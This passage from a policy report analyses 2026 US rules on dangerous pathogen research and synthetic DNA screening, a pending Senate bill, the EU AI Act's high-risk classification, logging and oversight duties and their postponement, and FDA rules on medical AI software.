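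Those who expect larger effects often worry about skilled attackers rather than novices. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that some of these tools could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible, instead of lowering the skill an attack requires. If so, skilled teams would gain the most, and experiments with novices would miss most of the danger. Brent and McKelvey (2025) do worry about less expert users. They claim in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated people towards a biological weapon, but their evidence concerns general AI models.

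Newer laboratory results weaken the argument from technical limits. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* describes an experiment in which researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Some of the designs worked when the researchers built them (16, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*). The experiment shows that AI can design a simple working virus, but not that it could design a dangerous one.

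War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, written by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, takes a position between the two camps. It argues that the tools already help moderately skilled people change some properties of existing viruses, but that they cannot invent a new virus from nothing and that nobody can make one without supplies that others control. On this view, controls on physical materials and general preparation for pandemics matter at least as much as controls on software.

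Direct evidence is hard to get because, as Guerra says, nobody can easily test the whole path from a model to an attack. Peppin and colleagues nevertheless recommend paying more attention to models built for biology and less to general-purpose models as a whole, which favours a domain trigger over a general one. They also warn against mandatory assessments that lack a sound scientific basis. This warning is a reason to use the current risk ratings to decide which tools to test, and to wait for the results before imposing legal duties.

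## US policies of 2026 on pathogen research and synthetic DNA

Two US policies issued in 2026 apply when someone plans to turn a biological AI model's design into physical material, and put no duties on the model's makers. The first, from July, withholds federal money from the most dangerous laboratory work on pathogens. The second, from November, requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from approved sellers that screen their orders. Both attach conditions to research money to carry out Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed in May 2025. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would extend screening to every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers.

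### Dangerous gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Virologists may use it to learn, for example, which changes would let an animal virus infect people. The United States Government (2026) set out which of this work it will no longer fund in its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July. Research counts as "dangerous" if it meets two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

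- making a biological agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

Second, the work must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions or lost trade in a farm product.

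The second condition narrows the definition a good deal. Gene therapists often change which cells a virus enters so that it carries a treatment to the right tissue. That change is on the list of outcomes, but it would rarely threaten public health. Reviewers could disagree, however, about whether a consequence is significant. The government calls the new definition a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. It can cover organisms that no list contains, including "mirror" organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules. But scientists can no longer find out for certain whether their work is covered by looking up an organism's name.

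Federal agencies may not fund work that meets the definition. They may fund research that could meet it, but only after an independent body has reviewed the project. Research falls into this second group if experts would expect one of the outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

### The exception for computer-only work

The policy applies when a proposal includes plans from *in silico* research to create or modify a dangerous agent. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even if the researchers use software to "design novel forms of biological agents".

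If a university group uses an AI model to propose variants of a virus's surface protein, a federal agency can fund that work without a gain-of-function review. If the group then applies for funding to build viruses with those proteins, it must first assess whether the viruses might spread more easily or escape immunity. Both rules apply regardless of the model's size, its training data or whether its weights are open.

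This boundary is easy to apply because a grant proposal normally describes any planned laboratory work. But it does not cover harm that a design could do by itself. A federally funded group could design a more dangerous virus on a computer and publish the result without breaching the ban, even though the policy's definition of negative consequences includes information hazards, meaning harm from the spread of knowledge.

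The government does not explain the exception, but one likely reason is that it wants more AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* points to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme begun in November 2025 to use AI in science, whose priorities include biotechnology. A ban on risky computational design would have affected some of that research.

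The exception does not apply if the work involves an "entity of concern". The policy bars funding for life sciences research in a country of concern, or by a listed institution or person anywhere outside the United States. Its definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, so an agency could not fund a project with a laboratory in a listed country even if that laboratory contributed only code. Officials had until 17 November 2026 to draw up the lists. The meaning of "involves" is less clear for software. An American group that downloads a model from a listed foreign institute is using that institute's work, but the research takes place in the United States, so the ban probably does not apply.

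The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) will also convene a group of agencies to monitor advances where biology meets AI. This role is smaller than that of the oversight body Nextgov describes, which would review how people use the technology. The policy sets no deadline for the group's first meeting and gives it no power to demand information from developers. OSTP must review the whole policy at least every four years.

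### Enforcement through research grants

The scientist who leads a project first decides whether it meets either definition and must confirm the answer in writing. An official at the institution then certifies the application, and the funding agency checks it. The independent review body may also audit a random sample of up to a quarter of negative answers each year. Self-classification has been a weakness of many of the other rules and proposals on biology and AI. A real chance of an audit would reduce that weakness, but the policy permits these audits without requiring them.

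If a project might be dangerous, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps the scientist weigh its risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. The review body should give its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases. If funded work unexpectedly turns out to be dangerous, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

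A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for new life sciences funding for up to five years. Agencies must also state in each award that compliance is "material" to their decision to pay. This wording refers to the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government that also lets private individuals sue on its behalf. An institution that gives a false answer on an application could lose more than the grant, and a colleague who knew about the false answer could bring the case.

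The policy does little to restrict privately funded research. An institution that receives federal funds must identify gain-of-function research that other funders pay for and report it each year, but the policy does not ban that research. It only encourages laboratories without federal funds to adopt similar checks, though failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for federal money. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such work would require legislation.

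Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to appoint their committees. The 2025 order's suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous projects continues until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the reviews.

### The DNA screening policy

A laboratory that wants a gene usually sends the sequence to a synthesis company, which makes the DNA and mails it back. In 2002, scientists used chemical synthesis to make poliovirus. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private groups responded by developing screening software in the mid-2000s, which synthesis companies could choose to use.

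The federal government first made screening a condition of research funding in April 2024, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. President Trump's 2025 order required agencies to revise or replace that framework. They
replaced it with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the new policy's main terms.

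Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory), only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The 2024 framework already restricted where funded researchers could buy, although 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, describes the new requirement as the first of its kind. The larger change is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards, will now check whether the screening works.

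| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Screening software | Whatever the seller chose, including its own | Only software that NIST has verified |
| Evidence of compliance | Mostly the sellers' own statements | Certification, with tests by NIST |
| Sequences screened | Each stretch of 200 nucleotides (letters of DNA) in an order | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | Rules on their sale and on each job they run |
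| Reports of suspicious orders | From sellers | From sellers and operators of screening software |

When an order arrives, the seller verifies the customer and runs the sequence through the approved software. If the software flags the order, the software's operator reports it directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The seller reports any concern that it cannot resolve. It must also keep its records for at least eight years, so investigators could trace an order long after delivery. The proposed European Biotech Act would require three years.

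A benchtop DNA synthesis machine may run a job only if verified screening software has authorised it, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. The rule extends screening to DNA that laboratories make on their own machines, since no seller checks those sequences.

The penalties resemble those in the July policy and include immediate loss of funding, up to five years of ineligibility, and liability under the False Claims Act. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a reason to control purchases centrally. The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, so all of them should apply by about 11 October 2027.

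### From matching lists to judging function

Under the 2024 framework, a stretch of DNA was a "sequence of concern" if its closest match belonged to an organism or toxin on a federal control list, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Sellers were to make this comparison using either the DNA itself or the protein it encodes. Sequences identical to one in an unlisted organism were exempt, because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless ones. The test's advantage is consistency, since two sellers who use the same database and software should reach the same answer.

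The test works as long as dangerous sequences resemble known ones. In nature they often do, because proteins with the same function tend to descend from a common ancestor. AI design weakens this link between function and sequence. For example, the fluorescent protein that researchers designed with ESM3 glows like its natural relatives despite its unusual sequence. If a harmful protein could also keep its function without resembling known ones, a list of known agents would be a poor way to identify dangerous sequences.

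A study in *Science* in October 2025 found some evidence of this problem. Existing screening software missed some protein sequences that AI had redesigned, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers worked only on computers and did not show that any redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies distributed fixes before the paper appeared. The study supports judging sequences by function, but it also shows that developers can improve software that relies on matching.

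The Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) had already recommended expanding screening, as knowledge and methods allow, to all sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The screening standard was due to change on 13 October 2026. On 2 October, Ram's *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026) reported that the government still had not issued the guidance sellers needed to apply the new standard.

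A sequence's function is much harder to judge than its resemblance to other sequences. A gene that helps one microbe cause disease may do nothing harmful in another, and a newly designed protein may have no test results. Developers of screening software would benefit from the functional data on viruses that the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would restrict. Unless the rules gave these developers access, restricting the data could make DNA screening less accurate.

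The November policy makes NIST responsible for a list of sequences of concern and an algorithm for identifying them. This should spare individual sellers from deciding what counts as dangerous. How well the policy deals with AI-designed sequences will depend largely on that algorithm and how often NIST updates it.

### The bill to cover every seller

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026, joined by the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* lists four main provisions:

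- The Secretary of Commerce would require synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers.
- NIST would host a "sandbox", a setting in which to test biosecurity tools and more flexible rules.
- The government would assess its existing powers over biosecurity and plan how to simplify them and fill gaps.
- The executive branch would begin to carry out that plan as far as current law allows.

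The bill would require all companies that sell to American customers, including foreign ones, to screen, rather than tying the duty to the source of the buyer's research funding. According to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner commentary in favour of the bill, it would also set up audits and adversarial tests of the screening.

The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two and aim for a law early in the next Congress. It suggests giving the Commerce Department one year from then to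 issue binding rules, with a review every two years. On that schedule, rules for private buyers would probably not arrive before early 2028, some months after the November policy takes full effect.

### The case for regulating the physical step

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues for screening because synthesis companies are one of the few places where biological designs become biological material. A seller can examine an order the same way whether the sequence came from a chatbot, an open protein model or a scientific paper. Managed access to software cannot cover all of these sources, because developers have already published many models that nobody can monitor. Screening also avoids disputes over computing thresholds and the meaning of "general-purpose", and DNA sellers bear most of the cost instead of AI developers.

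That may help explain its support in the AI industry. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Such a law would cost them little. American DNA manufacturers also signed, and their support is better evidence that the idea is workable, because they would have to do the screening. They also have a commercial interest in a universal rule, because companies that screen now compete with others that save money by skipping the checks.

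The most serious weakness of the November policy is that it directly covers only buyers using federal grants, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to be one of them. Its wider benefit depends on sellers applying the same checks to everyone. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* that he hopes they will, according to 王. NTI notes that companies serving both federally funded and private buyers may do so, but that those serving only private buyers have little reason to accept the cost. This is a strong argument for S. 3741, which would close the gap within the American market.

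A US law would have less effect abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China and wants the US and Chinese governments to discuss screening in their talks on AI. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, find that many providers, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen. More optimistically, Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to American buyers, without waiting for a treaty. She also points to parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand. The incentive to keep American buyers is weaker for companies that sell mainly in their home markets.

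Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raises two further objections in 王's account. Screening cannot catch scientists who modify organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. The rules for benchtop synthesisers cover only new machines, and many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy the older ones back or offer trade-ins. Gronvall considers screening necessary but would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

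Success also depends on NIST having enough money and staff. It has to write the standards, verify the software, test sellers and maintain the list and algorithm, all "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worries that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without secure funding. Without the money, sellers could receive certificates that are poor evidence of how well they screen. Esvelt also expects a large increase in work for university biosafety officers.

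Outsiders may find it hard to judge the results. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants public information to remain vague enough that nobody can easily identify a weak provider. That is sensible for security, but the public would then largely have to trust NIST's account of how providers performed.

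Monrad and colleagues call the November policy a big step towards these goals. They also accept that technological advances could make screening less reliable than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority. Automation is one reason to look beyond DNA orders. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a test protein from $698 to $422 per gram, although people still had to keep the laboratory running. Sentinel Bio has started a second programme on other physical steps, including automated laboratories, companies that do experiments under contract, and the supply of live pathogens.

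## The EU list of high-risk uses

Software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers can do harm as soon as somebody acts on its output, so it gives regulators no physical step to control, as a DNA order does. The EU's AI Act regulates such software by its intended purpose. Separately from its rules on general-purpose models, the Act classes certain finished systems as "high-risk", whatever their size. Providers of these systems must build in logging and human oversight and give the authorities access to their records.

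None of these duties applies yet. A July 2026 law postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6, a system can become high-risk in two ways. One is through Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws on goods such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The system must be a product covered by one of these laws or a safety component of such a product, and the product must require assessment by an outside body. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) explain that the scope is narrow to spare low-risk products with AI features. In a lift, a system that stops the doors from closing on somebody would be a safety component, but one that predicts demand to shorten waiting times would not, unless its failure could endanger people.

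Cars and aircraft are in a separate part of Annex I, and the high-risk requirements apply to them only once legislators write those requirements into the laws for those sectors. The EU's amending law of July 2026 moved machinery into the same part.

The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas:

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions |
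| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| Education | Deciding on admissions; evaluating what students have learned; detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Filtering job applications; deciding on promotion or dismissal; monitoring staff |
| Essential services | Deciding who gets public benefits; scoring a person's creditworthiness; ranking emergency calls |
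| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence, or the risk that somebody will reoffend |
| Migration and borders | Helping officials to examine asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and elections | Helping judges to interpret facts and law; influencing how people vote |

Within these areas, only the uses that Annex III names are high-risk, so most software is not. For example, the list includes programs that score people's creditworthiness, but not those that score only companies or detect financial fraud. The areas do not include biology or scientific research, so a protein-design tool is not on the list, however dangerous it may be.

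### Who defines the purpose

The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation, so the provider has a good deal of control over whether the rules apply. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission proposes to consider all of this material together, which would limit that control. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising promotes the excluded use.

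According to the European Commission, adding a human who takes the final decision does not by itself remove a system from the list, because the system's purpose stays the same. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess the linked parts as one system. It would treat AI agents that work together towards a listed purpose in the same way.

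The guidelines are not binding. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions. The examples below come from the Act's recitals and the draft guidelines.

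| Condition | Probably exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | Replacing the teacher's grades without proper human review |
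| It prepares for an assessment | Finding the general legal rules for an official who handles a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

The conditions are all meant to cover systems that do not materially influence a decision. The Commission would interpret them narrowly but would not add a separate test of the remaining risk. A provider that meets one condition can therefore use the exemption even if its system still carries some risk.

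The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a judgement or prediction. The rule can also cover people who don't seem to be the system's subject. The Commission gives the example of a tool that checks whether recruitment decisions are consistent with earlier ones. Such a tool would normally fit the third condition, but it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

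Providers assess for themselves whether they qualify. They must document the assessment before they put the system on the market, show it to a national authority on request, and enter the system in an EU database that is mostly open to the public. The law of July 2026 shortened the database entry. Providers must still name the condition they rely on, but no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they offer the system. The stated aim was to cut costs without weakening protection. The change makes the public register less useful, because outsiders can see that a provider claims its system performs a "narrow procedural task" but not the reasons for that claim.

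### A hiring program in three versions

Suppose a company sells a program that reads CVs and ranks applicants by how well they suit a job. Annex III names systems that filter applications and evaluate candidates, so the program is on the list. It also uses personal data to predict how well somebody would do a job, which is profiling, so the exemption doesn't apply. The program is still high-risk if a recruiter makes the final decision. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, likewise advises employers that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a human's decision.

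The company then sells a reduced version that only converts CVs to a common layout and files them by vacancy. This is a narrow procedural task, and the program does not evaluate anyone. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the draft, suggests that purely logistical functions are likely to be exempt or outside the list. A provider that relies on the exemption has to register, but one that concludes its program was never on the list does not have to tell anyone. The formatting program would lose its exemption if it hid some CVs from the recruiter, or if it passed CVs to the ranking program in a way that affected the ranking.

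In the third version, a recruiter pastes the CVs into a general chatbot instead of buying either program, and asks for the ten best candidates. Under the draft guidelines, the chatbot could be high-risk if its maker presents it as a tool for any task. This would affect many general chatbots unless their makers clearly and consistently excluded hiring and the other listed uses.

If the maker has excluded hiring, Article 25 may transfer the provider's duties to the employer. It does this to any company that:

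- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The employer could fall under the third point, but it is unclear whether one recruiter's request changes the chatbot's purpose or is merely misuse. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

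An employer that became the provider would have to document and test a system it did not build. The original provider must normally help by supplying technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing, but not if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer would therefore get the least help from the chatbot makers that most clearly prohibit use in hiring, and would probably have to stop using the chatbot for hiring or buy a program designed for recruitment.

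An authority could also have trouble finding out about this use. The recruiter's managers may not know about it. The chatbot's maker may have a record of the conversation, but it is no longer the responsible provider.

### What the logs must contain

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. For most systems the Act does not say which events to record. It is precise only about remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares passing faces with a watchlist. Such a system must record at least:

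- the date and time at which each use started and ended;
- the reference database it searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

If a station camera scanned a thousand faces and matched one, an investigator could find out which image caused the match, who confirmed it and which watchlist it came from. The system need not keep the other 999 images. That protects passers-by, but nobody could then use the required log to find a wanted person the system had missed.

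The provider of the CV-ranking program has much less guidance. It could record every score, the model version and any change the recruiter made to the ranking, or it could record little more than errors and software updates and argue that this was enough to identify risks. Only the fuller log would help an authority find out whether the program treated older applicants unfairly.

No single list of events to log would suit an exam-marking program, a power grid and a border post, and technical standards can add the detail for each type of system. Logs also contain personal data, so recording everything would create risks for the applicants whom the rules aim to protect. These are good reasons not to put a long list in the Act, but the open wording makes the logging duty depend on standards that are late. The Act already sets a short minimum for one biometric use, and a similar minimum for hiring,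 such as each score and the recruiter's final choice, would be easy to state.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for hiring systems, because bias often becomes visible only over many decisions and a company may fill few posts in that time. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so if the logs have been deleted, an investigator could still learn how an old system was supposed to work but not see what it did.

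### Human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unusual behaviour, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

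For remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users of such systems.

The Act requires the log of a biometric system to identify the people who checked each match, but it has no equivalent requirement for hiring programs. A record of how often recruiters depart from a program's ranking would be one of the simplest signs of whether they exercise any judgement. Without it, an employer could formally comply with the Act while its recruiters accepted every suggestion.

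### Monitoring after sale and incident reports

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, including data from deployers. The Commission was originally going to require a standard template for their monitoring plans. The July 2026 law replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers can adapt their plans to their own organisations, but the plans will be harder to compare.

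Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must report as soon as they establish a link between their system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

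Discrimination can therefore be a reportable incident, but it is harder to notice than an accident. A rejected applicant rarely knows how a program scored other applicants, and the provider cannot easily check for ethnic bias without data on ethnicity, which EU law usually restricts. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The July 2026 law extended this permission to deployers, so an employer can now examine its own hiring results, though the law does not require it to.

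### What authorities can inspect

Article 74 gives national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data where they need it for their work. This access can be remote. To obtain source code, they must show that they need it to assess whether the system complies, and that tests based on the data and documents were not enough. Authorities investigating a bias complaint would usually learn more from the data and logs than from the code.

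Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can also obtain this documentation. Since July 2026, their requests have gone through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay.

The same law gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. The Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to explain its system or preserve data. To compel cooperation, it can impose periodic payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover per day. But it does not supervise an unrelated employer that uses the chatbot, so a case like the recruiter's could involve both the Office and a national authority.

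All these powers depend on the records companies have kept. An inspector who arrives a year after a hiring round may find excellent documentation but no logs.

### How hard systems are to classify

In March 2023, the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies, based on drafts of the Act. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) reports that 18 per cent were high-risk, 42 per cent were low-risk and 40 per cent were unclear. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. The unclear cases included systems in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

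These figures are no longer a good guide to the Act. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, which includes the 106 systems, lists several limits of the data. The systems come mainly from industry and disproportionately from Germany, and the classification did not account for the Article 6(3) exemption. For some systems, the classification was unclear only because the researchers knew too little about them, which would be less of a problem for a provider classifying its own product.

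The appliedAI Institute for Europe's later study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, examined 628 German AI start-ups. The researchers used legal experts, a language model and manual checks to classify the highest-risk use of each company's AI. They could not classify 69 companies, or 11 per cent. Of the other 559, about a quarter (142) were high-risk. Counting the unclear cases as either all low-risk or all high-risk gives a range of 23 to 34 per cent of all the companies, much narrower than in 2023.

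The final text may be clearer than the drafts, but the two studies differ too much in sample and method to show this. Neither study measures whether companies classify their own systems correctly. A start-up that has to pay for compliance may decide a doubtful case differently from a researcher with nothing at stake.

### The case for and against self-assessment

The Act relies on providers to describe a system's intended purpose and to decide whether that purpose is on the list and whether an exemption applies. Providers also check their own compliance for most of Annex III, since only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. This reliance on providers can go wrong, as it did under New York's earlier AI policy, when many firms decided that the policy did not cover them.

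Some safeguards in the EU system may prevent the same outcome. A provider that uses the exemption leaves a written assessment and a public entry, and an authority can examine the system, reclassify it and order changes. A provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules can be fined up to the same limit as a provider of a general-purpose model, though the limit is lower for smaller firms. Having officials approve every classification in advance would take far more staff and delay many harmless products.

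The register misses providers that never register because they consider their programs outside Annex III. To find them, authorities would have to rely on complaints, market checks or journalists. Extending the duty to document a classification to cover any system sold for use in one of the eight areas would help, but it would add paperwork for many low-risk products.

### How the Commission can change the list

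A fixed list also becomes outdated, because legislators cannot foresee every harmful use. The Act partly addresses this with an annual review. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use if it belongs to one of the eight areas and poses at least as much risk as those already listed. It must consider, among other things, whether people can avoid the system, how much power its user has over them and how easy the result is to reverse. Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months. The Commission can also remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk, and revise the conditions for exemption.

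This procedure is much faster than amending the Act, but it cannot create a new area. For example, the Commission could probably add software that ranks prospective tenants, as part of access to essential private services, while adding protein design would require a new law. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the text in force since July 2026, shows that the amending law kept the eight areas and this limit.

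A broader test, such as "any system that poses a significant risk", would go out of date more slowly than a list, but it would be harder to apply in advance, like the new US definition of dangerous research. Even with a list, appliedAI's researchers could not classify every system. A list seems better for hiring or credit, where the harmful uses are fairly well known. It would suit biology less well, because the same tool can be used to design a vaccine or to plan an attack without any change in the provider's stated purpose.

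### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before the rules for Annex III were due to apply. It delayed those rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for products under Annex I by a year, to 2 August 2028. The law did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 to 74, but in practice those articles have little to apply to until Article 6 makes systems high-risk.

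Legislators said they delayed the high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Both are real obstacles, particularly for duties as open-ended as the one on logs. But the delay means that three years after the Act entered into force, nobody will yet have evidence on whether its high-risk rules work.

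The effect will last longer for systems already in use. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but those intended for private employers have no such deadline. A CV-ranking program first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt from the logging duty until its design changed significantly, while an identical program first sold a few weeks later would have to comply from the start.

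## Medical software in the United States

The EU's duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, but American regulators have decades of experience with medical software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first medical device with AI in 1995. By September 2026 its list of such devices had 1,614 entries, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA cautions that the list is not comprehensive.

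As under the EU list, whether software is covered depends on the purpose its maker offers it for. Makers of covered software must provide evidence before sale and report certain failures afterwards. Researchers have begun to study how well these requirements work.

### The definition of a device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is a medical device if it is intended for use in diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. This definition applies regardless of the model's size or the data used to build it. The FDA does not usually regulate AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling or billing (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025).

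In December 2016 Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device through the 21st Century Cures Act. FDAnews' *Software Exclusions, Breakthrough Devices Featured in 21st Century Cures Act* describes exclusions for administrative software, lifestyle software, patient records and some programs that process or display clinical data. The Act also excludes some software that helps clinicians choose a test or treatment (decision support). The health secretary can bring an excluded function back under the law if it is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, but only after giving notice and taking comments.

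A software maker first judges for itself whether its product is a medical device. The FDA offers questions to help it decide in *Software Function Intended to Provide Clinical Decision Support*. A maker that concludes its product is not a device does not have to tell the FDA, so outsiders have no register of these decisions to check.

### Four conditions for decision support

Decision-support software is not a device if it meets all four conditions below. The FDA explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it revised on 6 January and corrected slightly on 29 January.

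1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a measuring system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional, and not to a patient.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

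Whether data counts as a signal or as medical information depends on how raw it is and how often it is measured. One glucose result from a laboratory is information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern. A program that summarises a radiologist's written findings can stay outside the definition of a device, while one that examines the scan itself is a device.

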